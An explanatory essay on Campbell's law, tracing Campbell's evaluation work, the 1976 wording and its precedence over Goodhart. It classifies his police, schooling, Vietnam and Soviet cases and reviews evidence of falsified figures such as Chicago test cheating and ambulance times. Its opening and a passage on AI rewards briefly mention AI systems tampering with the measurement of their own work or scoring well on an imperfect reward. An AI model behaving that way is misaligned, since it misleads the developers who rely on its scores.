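# Campbell's distinction between corrupting an indicator and distorting the process it measures

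## Who Donald Campbell was and what he meant by an indicator

Campbell's law holds that heavy use of a statistic to make decisions makes people more likely to corrupt it and also harms the activity it is supposed to track. The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell (1916–1996) gave the law its best-known form in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how to tell whether social programmes work. He spoke of two laws, though later writers usually quote them as one. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) draw a similar-looking distinction between systems that interfere with the measurement of their own work and systems that score well on a working but imperfect measure without doing what their developers wanted. Whether Campbell's two laws anticipate this distinction depends on what he meant by them, and he was writing about a fairly particular kind of work.

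### Testing whether reforms work

Donald Campbell taught at Northwestern University and later at Lehigh University, and served as president of the American Psychological Association. He trained in social psychology, but by the 1970s he preferred to call his work applied social science. His field was programme evaluation, or evaluation research, which studies whether a planned programme, such as a preschool scheme or a new traffic law, had the effect its sponsors promised. This is difficult because so much else changes at the same time.

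In 1955 Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and he announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell examined this claim in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), using an analysis he had made with the sociologist H. Laurence Ross. Before the crackdown, deaths had twice risen by more than 40 in a year and twice fallen by almost as much. Ribicoff had also probably acted because 1955 was so bad, and deaths tend to fall back towards the trend after an exceptionally bad year, whatever anyone does. Campbell then compared Connecticut with four similar states and found that its death rate fell faster than theirs from 1956 on. He concluded that the crackdown had done some good beyond the expected return to trend.

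Campbell wanted governments to test their reforms routinely. *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (Campbell, 1991), the printed text of a 1971 talk, describes a society that tries out solutions to recurrent problems, evaluates the outcomes on several dimensions and tries something else when a reform fails. Outsiders could access and reanalyse the records. Social scientists would only establish what a programme had done, while politicians would still choose the programmes. Campbell was not certain he wanted such a society, and he closed the talk by asking whether his listeners should really advocate "this monster of measurement and experimentation".

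Campbell thought fear was a large part of the problem. To get a programme adopted, its backers had to exaggerate what it would do, so an honest evaluation threatened their careers. He called this the overadvocacy trap. His remedy was to evaluate policies, not individual administrators, teachers or welfare clients. In the 1976 paper he defended this rule on moral grounds but admitted that it was also cowardice, since people whose careers are at stake can sabotage the evaluation. He kept this view, and AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, a summary of a version of the essay printed in 1998, quotes him "opposing the use of quantitative indicators for achieving managerial control" and recommending temporary measures for comparing programmes instead. The law therefore came from someone who wanted more measurement of social programmes but worried about its consequences.

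Campbell had reason to expect it. President Lyndon Johnson's "Great Society" laws of the mid-1960s, which covered poverty, education and health, included provisions for evaluation, and Congress was considering proposals for national social indicators and data banks. The federal government was paying for services whose results officials in Washington could not see directly. Robert McNamara had brought the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) into the Defense Department, and Johnson extended it to civilian agencies in 1965. Under PPBS, an agency justified its spending by comparing measured outputs with stated objectives. Campbell mentions PPBS, along with "scientific management" and "accountability", when he describes the pressure on police departments and army units to produce good figures. Yet he thought that hardly any major American social programme had been adequately evaluated.

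### The number and the thing behind it

*Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that can stand in for something nobody can measure directly. For example, a school district might give every ten-year-old the same 40-question mathematics test each May and look at each school's average.

The *process* is the activity or state of affairs people care about, here the children's learning of mathematics. The *indicator* is the number meant to show how the process is going, here the school's average. The *honest reading* is the value the agreed procedure gives when everyone carries it out as intended. Here that means the pupils have not seen the paper and work alone within the set time, and the markers follow the key. The *reported value* is the value that reaches the people who decide or reward, here the district office. If the honest reading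 is 24, the reported value is normally 24 too. But if a teacher corrects some answer sheets after the pupils have gone home, the office may receive 29 while the honest reading is still 24.

"Honest" describes only the procedure, so an honest reading can still mislead. *Validity* is a separate property that describes how well an indicator supports the conclusions people draw from it about the process. If the pupils spend the spring practising the exact question formats that the test uses, the honest reading may climb to 29, but the district would be wrong to conclude that the children know that much more mathematics. Validity also depends on which conclusion is drawn. An average of 24 may be decent evidence that this year's pupils do about as well as last year's, but poor evidence that the school is a good one.

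Campbell thought psychologists could teach the other social sciences something about measurement. In 1976 he complained that most economists treated the available figures as though they were perfect. Psychologists had spent decades criticising their own tests and had learned to recognise degrees of validity between worthlessness and perfection. They also separated constant error, which pushes every result the same way, from variable error, which scatters results at random. He warned that bias is easy to overlook if validity means only a correlation with some outside criterion. For example, if a leaked question paper adds exactly five points to every pupil's score, the correlation between the scores and any other measure of mathematical skill stays the same, because adding a constant does not affect a correlation. But the average, which is the figure the district looks at, is five points too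 high.

His usual advice was to use several indicators, all of them imperfect, and preferably imperfect in different ways.

If the district starts paying schools according to their averages, the average becomes a *proxy*, a measure that people reward or optimise in place of the goal itself. An indicator used as a target is one kind of proxy. Another is the *reward* used in a common method of training AI systems. The system attempts a task many times, a program or a second model gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of behaviour more frequent. Developers choose the reward to stand for what they want, but it can differ from what they want in the same way that a test average differs from learning.

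### Earlier versions of the law

Parts of the idea already appear in *Reforms as Experiments*. Campbell predicts that administrators will sabotage any measurement system that threatens them, and he warns advocates of social indicators to expect "politically motivated changes in record keeping" once the public starts using the figures. His example is Chicago, where recorded petty thefts shot up after Orlando Wilson took over and reorganised the police, while recorded homicides hardly moved. Wilson had predicted the jump because he was also reforming the bookkeeping, which meant that reported thefts could rise steeply with no change in stealing. Campbell adds that Wilson had little choice, because if he had left the records alone, resentful patrolmen could have made crime appear to surge by recording the many complaints they had previously kept out of the books.

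Another passage comes closer to the second law. Campbell writes that the social indicators approach will tend to make the indicators the goal of social action, in place of the problems "they but imperfectly indicate", and that there will be a temptation to legislate changes in the numbers. His example is Germany's divorce law of 1900, which sharply changed the divorce rate without any sign that marriages had become happier or even more stable. The law made the divorce rate a less valid indicator of marital discord, even with every divorce correctly counted. In 1969, then, Campbell had described corrupted records and misdirected effort, but he had not yet said outright that pursuing an indicator damages the process it measures.

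In the 1971 talk, Campbell also made the general claim that indicators are likely to change in validity once they are used to make social decisions. He did not say whether their validity would rise or fall. Records that unexpectedly received public attention might afterward be "better kept, or more defensively and biasedly kept", and he proposed an experiment to find out which. Researchers would use freedom of information law to copy the records of half the federal agencies with regional headquarters in Chicago. A year later, they would compare the quality of those records with the records of the agencies they had never visited. By the 1976 paper, he had replaced this open question with two laws, which he himself called pessimistic.

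Those laws are usually dated to 1976, the year of a reprint. Campbell presented a version of the paper at a conference on social psychology in Visegrád, Hungary, on 5–10 May 1974. That September, Dartmouth College and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development held a conference on social research and public policy, and Lyons (1975), *Social research and public policies*, published its papers, including Campbell's. The text that most people cite came out in December 1976 as number 8 in an occasional paper series, with a note that Dartmouth's Public Affairs Center had given permission to reprint it. Its bibliography still lists another paper from the September conference as part of "this volume", which suggests that the text was reprinted from the Dartmouth book with little editing. If so, the famous sentence was in print by 1975. The journal *Evaluation and Program Planning*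 later published the paper as Campbell (1979), *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, and the *Journal of MultiDisciplinary Evaluation* reprinted it as Campbell (2011).

Some quotations of the law extend it to any quantitative social indicator "or even some qualitative indicator". Those words are not in Campbell's 1976 statement of the law or in the 1971 talk as printed in 1991. They may come from a later version of the talk, which he revised for a 1988 collection of his papers and again for the essay printed in 1998, but that is a guess. If the addition is his, it would extend the law from statistics to inspectors' judgements and written reviews.

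### Goodhart, Strathern and who came first

Most people know the idea as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who published a paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote the paper's central remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The regularities at issue were stable relations between the quantity of money and other economic variables, such as interest rates and incomes. When a central bank tries to use such a relation to steer the economy, banks and borrowers adapt to the new policy, and the relation stops holding.

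The popular version of Goodhart's law is shorter: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers interested in open scholarship, traces it to a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had written much the same thing a year earlier and attached Goodhart's name to it. In her example, the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class result in their examinations, the less that result distinguishes one student from another. Goodhart had written about a relation between variables and an attempt at control. Strathern's version is about a single measure and a target, which brings it much closer to Campbell's subject than to central banking.

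Jeff Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell probably preceded Goodhart, since versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant grant that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", and Manheim states more firmly in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) that Campbell noted the problem first and Goodhart noted it independently afterwards. Campbell's lead is about six years for the general idea but much shorter for the two-part sentence, because Goodhart's paper and the Dartmouth volume both date from 1975. The shorter lead rests on Campbell's 1974 talk at Visegrád. The published paper mentions only that he gave "a version" there, so the audience may not have heard the sentence itself.

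The two men also made different claims. Write *S* for a school's average score and *M* for how much mathematics its pupils know. Goodhart's claim is that *S* and *M* stop moving together once someone puts pressure on *S*. It doesn't cover changes in *M* alone, so it would hold in a district where teachers altered the answer sheets every May and otherwise taught exactly as well as before. Campbell claimed in addition that *M* itself tends to be lower than it would have been if nobody had used the score to make decisions.

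## What the 1976 paper says about the two effects

Both claims come from one sentence near the end of the 1976 paper, in a section of about six pages headed "Corrupting Effect of Quantitative Indicators". Campbell begins the section with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' indices of unemployment and the cost of living. Because such figures had become a regular part of political decisions, he suggested thinking of them as "akin to voting in political elections". People expect attempts to rig an election, and he thought they should also expect attempts to rig a statistic once jobs and money depended on it.

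### The wording of the laws

The sentence starts with a condition, "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", and makes two predictions. The first is about the indicator: "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is about what the indicator measures: "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. Campbell himself treats these as separate laws, calling them "pessimistic laws" just before the sentence and "these two laws" just after it.

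Both predictions involve corruption, which has probably made it easier for later writers to conflate them. The first is that people will corrupt the indicator, and the second is that using the indicator will corrupt their work.

The first law predicts only that people will be under pressure to corrupt an indicator, which is less than readers usually take from it. If officials try to bend a statistic and safeguards stop them, the law still holds and the statistic is still accurate. The cost-of-living index seems to be a case of this. Campbell names it at the start of the section as an index that already plays a part in political decisions, and five pages later he lists it among the indicators that "seem relatively immune to distortion". This example would count against a law that heavy use ruins an indicator, but it is consistent with Campbell's law, which only requires that some people would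 like to bend the index. The second law does predict damage, but the word "apt" makes it a tendency.

Both laws are also comparative claims that more use of an indicator brings more trouble. One heavily used statistic going wrong is therefore fairly weak support, because little-used statistics go wrong too. Campbell knew this, and earlier in the paper he warns that new administrations often change how they keep records, as Orlando Wilson had done in Chicago.

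Only one of Campbell's cases compares a heavily used figure with a little-used one. In Chicago, elections had elaborate precautions against cheating, while the census had few. People in the region nevertheless distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census, despite its undercount of young black men, and Campbell thought they were right. He attributed the difference to how the figures were used. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had for decades ignored even the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each census. The evidence is thin, because it rests on how much people trusted the two figures rather than on a count of the errors in either, and because elections differ from censuses in many other ways.

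Campbell said the laws held "at least for the U.S. scene" and called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", though he took it seriously. The geographical limit suited the paper's first audience, in Hungary, whom he asked to judge how far the same problems would arise in their own settings. A few pages later he loosened the limit, because the literature on Soviet industry made him think the problem might be universal.

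### Three cases of double damage

In three places Campbell says explicitly that the same pressure damaged both the indicator and the process. One is about the clearance rate, the proportion of reported crimes that the police have solved. He took the case from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who rode with the detectives of a west coast police department and published his observations in *Justice Without Trial* (1966). Howard Becker explains in a review of the book how the rate worked. The police counted a crime as cleared once they were satisfied that someone they had arrested was responsible for it, even without a conviction or a trial. Superiors judged detectives and whole units by the rate, and a detective's promotion and income could depend on it.

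Suppose a department receives 100 burglary complaints and solves 20 of them, a clearance rate of 20 per cent. If officers do not record 20 of the unsolved complaints, the rate becomes 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. If they record all 100 but persuade a burglar they have already caught to confess to ten of the unsolved burglaries, the rate becomes 30 per cent. In either case, the police have caught no more burglars.

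Campbell writes that officers failed to record complaints, or waited until they had solved the crime, and that this was hard to check because nobody else kept a list. Becker adds that they could file an ambiguous case under a heading such as "suspicious circumstance", which did not enter the calculation. The confessions were part of plea bargaining, in which a prisoner pleads guilty to an agreed crime for an agreed punishment, saving the court a trial. Campbell thought plea bargaining was probably harmless in most instances, but combined with the clearance rate, it meant that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more old burglaries. He concluded that the pressure had produced "both corruption of the indicator itself and a corruption of the criminal justice administered".

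Campbell reaches a similar verdict on achievement tests. Schools in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, tried *performance contracting*, in which they paid outside contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, based on how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors brought teaching machines and individual lessons, but they also taught pupils the answers to specific questions that would be on the final test.

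The contractors argued in their defence that everyone had agreed to define the goal as higher scores on that one test. Campbell calls this an "operational-definitionalist" argument, after the doctrine that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. If the doctrine were right, the contractors would have had a good case, because there would be no learning behind the score for them to neglect. Most people found the affair scandalous anyway. They were less sure about tutoring children on similar questions from other tests, which was still under debate when Campbell wrote.

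Campbell himself thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators as long as teachers aim at general competence. When the scores become the goal, he argued, the tests "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and also distort education itself. He asserted this distortion without giving figures to show that the Texarkana children learned less than they would have with ordinary teaching. They were getting supplementary lessons, so they may have learned more.

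The Vietnam body count began as an attempt at honest reporting. Early in the war, the South Vietnamese and American armies gave out unverifiable and implausibly large estimates of enemy casualties. A cautious count of only the bodies the enemy left on the battlefield replaced them, even if this missed many of the dead. But the army began to judge battalions and other units by the count. According to Campbell, this created a new military goal of having bodies to count that competed with older goals such as holding territory, and senior officers passed the pressure down to commanders in the field. Guerrilla war made this worse because people of any age and either sex might be fighters, and it was often unclear who was.

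Campbell ends with Lieutenant William Calley, who took part in the killing of hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968. In Campbell's account, Calley was collecting bodies for the weekly report on his unit's effectiveness, and worship of the body count had led to "a reduction in the validity of that indicator" and to "a corruption of the social processes it was designed to reflect". Campbell cites no source for this explanation of Calley's motives. The body count could plausibly have contributed to the massacre, but soldiers have killed civilians in many wars without one.

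### Two ways to corrupt an indicator

In all three of Campbell's verdicts, the process gets worse. His descriptions of the damage to the indicator vary, and they cover two different things. He refers to corruption of the indicator in the police case, and says that the tests lose their value as indicators and that the body count loses validity.

An indicator can be corrupted in two ways. The first is a *false record*, where the reported value differs from the honest reading because someone altered, withheld or misclassified data, as when burglary complaints are never recorded. The second is *validity loss without falsification*, where the honest reading rises without a matching improvement in the process. The imaginary pupils who practised the test's question formats all spring are an example. Campbell's second law is about *process distortion*, where the process itself gets worse because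 people act to raise the indicator.

The coached pupils' scores are genuine, but their test has still become a poorer guide to what they know. Summarizing the two laws as "falsified numbers" and "degraded practice" leaves out this case, although it fits the missing complaints and the lenient sentences well enough.

Campbell lists the lost value of the tests and the distorted teaching as two results, joined by "both" and "and", just as he does with the police. This is a reason not to place the coached pupils under the second law, even though a change in the teaching spoiled the score. His 1969 example of the German divorce law was also a loss of validity with no harm to the process.

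Which effects the burglars' confessions have depends on whether they are true. Campbell reports that Skolnick believed many of the burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. A false confession corrupts the indicator by recording a burglary as solved when it is not. It also distorts the process, because it shortens a guilty man's sentence and gives the police a reason to stop looking for whoever committed the burglary.

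Becker treats the confessed crimes as real and sees a paradox: the more crimes a man has committed, the more easily he is likely to get off. If the crimes are real, the record is correct, but the clearance rate has still risen without the detectives getting any better at catching burglars. The rate has lost validity without being falsified, and the burglar still gets his lighter sentence. The practice was not limited to Skolnick's city. Gill (1987), in *Clearing Up Crime*, describes how police in Merseyside, England, raised their clearance rate by getting imprisoned offenders to admit to further offences without the threat of prosecution, which did little for victims or public safety.

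### Cases with a single effect

Most of Campbell's other cases, as he describes them, show only one of the two effects. He writes that the "main effect" of President Richard Nixon's crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, because police left offences unrecorded or moved them into less serious classes. He does not mention any harm to policing.

One of Campbell's sources was an early version of Seidman and Couzens (1974), *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, a study of Washington, D.C., which Nixon had proposed as a model city for law enforcement. The FBI's national Crime Index excluded thefts under $50, so an officer who valued a stolen radio at $49 kept the theft out of the index. Jerry Wilson became the city's police chief in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime.

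Seidman and Couzens compared thefts above and below the $50 line. Inflation should slowly push more thefts above $50, and in Washington the share above that line had been growing until 1969. That trend broke sharply in 1970. Monthly counts of large and small thefts had risen and fallen roughly together since 1962, but they stopped doing so after Wilson arrived. The police replied that petty thefts from old complaint books had begun to enter the statistics, but the pattern remained when Seidman and Couzens excluded all thefts under $5. An outside firm later examined 440 reports of thefts valued between $35 and $65 and found 74 errors, 64 of which made the offence look less serious than it was.

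This is good evidence that officers undervalued stolen property, but not that the false figures were the crackdown's main effect. In the published study, Seidman and Couzens conclude only that downgrading accounts for "at least part of the decline" in recorded crime, which is a weaker claim than Campbell's. The city had also enlarged its police force from about 3,000 officers to about 5,000 and greatly expanded treatment for drug addicts, and either change might have reduced crime itself.

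Soviet factories are the opposite case. Campbell writes that the money value, weight and number of products were all useful summaries of a factory's output until planners made them official goals. Factories with a target for money value then stuck to one product, because retooling for another would have interrupted production. Those with a target for weight favoured the heaviest items, such as the largest nails in a nail factory, and those with a target for the number of items favoured the smallest. The country ended up with too many of some goods and too few of others that were badly needed. In Campbell's account the factories weighed and counted their nails correctly, and the only harm he names is to production. Tonnage must also have become a poorer guide to useful output, as he implies by saying that the figures had been useful before.

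Campbell found a similar American example in Peter Blau's research on government offices. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick interviews that did little good. When it rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a practice known as "creaming". The recorded interviews and placements may all have been real.

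Campbell also passes on a rumour about compensatory education, meaning extra teaching for disadvantaged children. Some programmes were said to give the first test in a way that kept scores as low as possible, so that the second test would show a larger gain. This comes close to falsifying the record, as does teaching the actual test questions in Texarkana. In both cases the testers or teachers break the agreed procedure, and the reported gain is larger than it would have been if they had followed it, although nobody changes an answer sheet.

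The other rumour was that programmes took only the children with the lowest scores on the first test. If a child who usually gets 20 questions out of 40 right has a bad morning and gets 15, the child will probably score about 20 on another morning, for the same reason that Connecticut's traffic deaths were likely to fall after an exceptionally bad year. A programme full of such children can show a gain of several marks without teaching them anything, even when both tests are given and scored honestly. Choosing the lowest scorers may be a sensible way to share out extra teaching, but it makes the gain poor evidence that the teaching worked.

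The same statistical effect can make a programme look bad. Earlier in the paper, Campbell argues that it almost certainly explains why the main evaluation of Head Start, the federal preschool programme, found that the three-month version did harm. The evaluators compared its pupils with children from a population that was already doing better, and their statistical adjustments did not fully correct for the difference. Campbell blames the method rather than cheating, so a misleading figure does not by itself show that anyone was under pressure.

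Campbell's cases are sorted below by what people altered. "Implied" marks an effect that he does not name but that follows from his description.

| Case | What people altered | False record | Validity loss without falsification | Process distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago votes and census | No particular act named; votes were under pressure and the census was not | Suspected in the votes | Not stated | Not stated |
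| Complaints unrecorded or recorded late | The list of reported crimes | Yes | No | Not stated |
| False confessions for leniency | Which crimes counted as solved, and the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| True confessions for leniency | How many old crimes a prisoner admitted, and the sentence | No | Implied | Yes |
| Nixon's crime crackdown | Whether and how police classed an offence | Yes | No | Not stated |
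| Blau's employment office | The length of interviews and the choice of clients | No | Implied | Yes |
| Texarkana, actual test questions | What pupils knew about the test beforehand | Close to it | No | Yes |
| Tutoring on similar questions | What pupils practised | No | Yes | Yes, in Campbell's view |
| Lowered first tests (rumoured) | How testers gave the first test | Close to it | No | Not stated |
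| Selection of the lowest scorers (rumoured) | Which children entered the programme | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Soviet factory targets | The mix of products | No | Implied | Yes |
| Vietnam body count | Whom soldiers killed, and whom they counted as enemy | Implied | Yes | Yes |

The body count could be falsified, and it could also distort the fighting it was meant to measure. If soldiers killed a civilian and reported an enemy fighter, the killing and the false record were part of the same act, much as they are in a false confession. But a unit that counted only real fighters could still have misled its generals by seeking kills in places that did not matter to the war.

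Campbell expected the same to happen to opinion surveys. He thought that Americans who took part in surveys would soon have a right to know what the results were for and to use them for their own political purposes. He predicted that in politically active neighbourhoods, local organisations would campaign for particular answers to surveys about public services, and some people would attempt something like stuffing a ballot box. Stuffing would create false records, but a campaign could change the result even if every interviewer followed the rules and recorded answers accurately, for example if residents exaggerated their complaints in the hope of better services. He still thought surveys would be useful if researchers developed safeguards in time.

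### Campbell's remedies

Campbell's proposals start from cases where someone caught the cheating. An outside evaluator discovered what the Texarkana contractors were doing, and in a later trial of performance contracting the Seattle Teachers' Union "provided the watchdog role". Campbell wanted researchers to study how such discoveries come about and then to build the features that led to them into other programmes.

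The teachers' union was not neutral. The Shanker Institute's *Performance Contracting* (1971) sets out the union side's case against these contracts and compares them to quackery, arguing that no honest doctor would guarantee a cure and that teaching is a less developed art than medicine. People who think this have more reason to look hard for cheating by a contractor than to publicise a contractor's success. Campbell might not have minded this bias, since he thought that scientists were partisans too, and that science probably owed much of its objectivity to others being able to repeat experiments.

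Campbell was also less keen on outside evaluators than the Texarkana story suggests. Earlier in the paper, he says that government agencies' policy of separating evaluation from the people who ran a programme was not working. The outsiders often did not know what had happened in the programme, and their conflicts with its staff got worse. He suggested letting the staff evaluate their own work while outsiders audited the records, as accountants do. He also favoured splitting large national evaluations into two or more contracts so that each could check the others, and inviting research team members to publish minority reports.

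An audit is a good way to find missing complaints, but it is much less help with the nail factory, because an auditor who reweighs the nails will find that the weight is correct. Elsewhere in the paper, Campbell makes a proposal that would help with the nail factory, though he does not connect it with the two laws. He wanted evaluators to routinely collect the judgements of staff, clients, families and other observers. If these contradicted the numbers, evaluators should treat the numbers as suspect until they understood why. In the nail example, the observers could include carpenters, who would have noticed that they could not buy small nails.

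Campbell also proposed studying indicators that seem to resist distortion, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. The census is an odd choice after the Chicago comparison, because he had just attributed its good reputation to how rarely it was used for political decisions. It may have had no special protection and escaped distortion only because few people cared what it showed. The cost-of-living index is more promising because politicians did use it, but he does not say what had protected it from distortion.

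Finally, Campbell returns to his usual advice to use several imperfect indicators. He says that he and many others assumed this would ease the problem, but that V. F. Ridgway, who had written about performance measures in 1956, doubted it. A summary in Martin of *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* gives Ridgway's reasons. Ridgway agreed that single measures cause trouble. For instance, investigators in a law enforcement agency had to complete eight cases a month, so towards the end of the month they picked quick, easy ones and left more urgent cases waiting. But if managers use several measures, each worker has to guess whether an improvement on one is worth a decline on another. Managers can settle this by combining the measures into one weighted score, but when the Air Force did so, it caused tension between crews and lower morale, among other problems.

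Campbell was thinking of an evaluator who wants to know whether a programme worked. If test scores have risen but parents and next year's teachers see no difference in the children, the disagreement is useful because it gives the evaluator reason to doubt the scores. Ridgway was concerned with the workers whose performance is being measured, for whom every additional measure is another demand. The two views are compatible as long as the evaluator's indicators carry no rewards or penalties for staff, a condition close to Campbell's rule against evaluating individuals.

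That arrangement may be hard to keep up. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* reports another of Ridgway's points, that people are likely to treat even a measure meant purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. If so, teachers may start working towards a test score as soon as the district starts collecting it, before anyone uses it to make a decision.

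## False records: changing the number and not the process

Teaching to a test at least changes the children's lessons, whereas correcting their answer sheets changes only the reported scores. In a few places, researchers have estimated how often people give in to the pressure that Campbell's first law predicts.

### From an event to a published figure

Seidman and Couzens describe a crime statistic as the end of a chain. Ideally, only the number of crimes would affect the published total. But once a burglar has taken a television from a flat, for example, people can interfere at every later link in the chain.

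The tenant first has to complain to the police. In the 1960s, according to the main national survey of the time, Americans did not report about two-thirds of burglaries and a third of robberies. This does not make the police figures false, because the agreed procedure counts only crimes the police know about. But if the tenant comes to the station and an officer talks him out of complaining, the officer has withheld data. The police files will contain no trace of this, although the tenant will probably remember it.

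The officer who visits the flat then has to write a report. He can radio back that he found no crime, or file nothing, which leaves a call without a matching report. Thomas Gibbons, who became Philadelphia's police commissioner in 1952, discovered that one district handled 5,000 more complaints than it had recorded. He installed a central reporting system, and the city's count of major crimes rose from 16,773 in 1951 to 28,560 in 1953.

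Once there is a report, someone has to classify it. The officer can ignore the break-in, call the burglary a theft and put a low value on the stolen television. Robbery is harder to play down because the victim was there, but officers sometimes do it. In Baltimore in 1971, a police report listed a robbery as a simple theft and the victim as uninjured. The man told a reporter that the robber had punched him repeatedly in the face and that he was still wearing a bloodstained bandage when the officer interviewed him. Misclassification leaves more evidence than a missing report does, since a reviewer can compare the heading with the description and an insurer may value the television differently.

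The last two steps are counting the reports and publishing the figures. A supervisor can reclassify hundreds of reports without leaving the office, and the officials who publish the figures can drop a category or withhold a bad month's numbers. This takes far fewer people than having every patrolman distort his own reports. But unless someone also alters the original reports, an auditor can use them to redo the count.

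### Cheating in Chicago's schools

The best estimate of how common false records are comes from schools. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools, where pupils took a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics every May. They had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes, counting each year separately.

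They looked for two signs. The first was a large rise in scores that disappeared a year later, because a pupil whose teacher corrected the answer sheet has learned nothing extra to take into the next test. They ranked each class's average gain against all others in the same grade, subject and year, and combined two years of ranks:

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

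A rank of 0.95 means that the class made a larger gain than 95 per cent of the other classes. A class with a rank of 0.95 one year whose pupils rank 0.10 the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If a good teacher produced the same first gain and the pupils ranked 0.60 the following year, the class would score 0.90 + 0.16 = 1.06.

The second sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. A hurried teacher might fill in the same run of correct answers for half the class, so Jacob and Levitt looked for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also checked how similar the pupils' answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated on certain questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

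Large score swings and suspicious answers can each appear in an honest class. Across most of the range of suspicious answers, the two were only weakly related, but large swings suddenly became much more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relation from the middle of the range to the top and treated the excess of large swings as cheating. They estimated that cheating occurred on at least one test in 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year. Their estimates ranged from 3.4 to 5.6 per cent, depending on where they drew the line for a suspicious class.

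This method is indirect and assumes that the weak relation would have continued to the top of the range if nobody had cheated. In spring 2002, the school system let the researchers check it by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the regular test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows average gains since spring 2001, in points on the test's standard scale. The typical gain across the city on the regular test was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in mathematics.

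| Classes chosen for the retest | Reading, regular test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, regular test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The classes in the first row lost most or all of their extra gain, while those in the last row kept nearly all of theirs. Another group of classes, chosen at random, fell only from 14.5 points to 12.2. Jacob and Levitt had identified the suspect classes before the retest, so this is strong evidence that they were detecting cheating. The results do not show which kind of cheating, because Jacob and Levitt never saw the answer sheets and could not tell a teacher who changed answers afterwards from one who gave them out during the test.

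Chicago also offers a better test of Campbell's claim that corruption increases the more an indicator is used for decisions than his own comparison of votes with the census. Until 1996, teachers and parents mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. The city then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached national norms in reading, and to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. These rules threatened weak classes far more than strong ones. In a class one standard deviation below average, the estimated chance of cheating on a given test rose by 0.43 percentage points because of probation and by about 0.65 because of the rule on holding pupils back. The usual rate was only 1.1 per cent. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

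Nor were the penalties severe, since the city did not actually reconstitute any elementary school on probation during those years.

### Unlikely gaps and spikes

When a reward depends on crossing a line, false records tend to collect on one side of it. Seidman and Couzens give an example from Washington, where they divided thefts at $50. In the 26 months up to Jerry Wilson's appointment as police chief, the number of large thefts accounted for about 81 per cent of the month-to-month variation in small ones. In the next 22 months, it accounted for less than 9 per cent. They concede that their statistical test was not entirely satisfactory, because its errors were correlated from one month to the next, but the change is large enough to see on a graph.

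They then looked more casually at 29 other cities. Baltimore and five others showed a similar pattern in their theft figures, which suggests that undervaluing stolen goods was fairly common. In January 1973, the FBI began counting thefts of any value in its index. Police no longer had a reason to write $49 on a report, but researchers also lost their way of detecting the practice.

English ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of calls about immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Few did so until 2002, when the government began to give the services public ratings of zero to three stars, and chief executives risked dismissal for a bad one. Recorded response times then improved sharply. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that a health inspectorate found evidence that staff in a third of the services had "corrected" response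 times to less than eight minutes.

The evidence was a jump in the number of responses at eight minutes in some services, followed by an immediate drop. Response times normally tail off gradually, with somewhat fewer ambulances arriving in the ninth minute than in the eighth. Inspectors tested for a break in this pattern by fitting a trend to the calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00 and using it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00 (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). In most of the services with a significant break, the actual number fell outside the range that should contain 95 per cent of such results.

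One service had a spike at every minute because its record-keeping was so poor that staff often rounded times to the nearest minute. An odd distribution is therefore a reason to investigate, but the cause may only be rounding.

The corrections also explain only a small part of the improvement. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections raised a service's result by at most 6 per cent, whereas reported performance had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the ratings did make ambulances faster. They are more worried about which calls counted as life-threatening. Each service decided this for itself, and the proportion of calls classified as life-threatening varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to suit the time achieved, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

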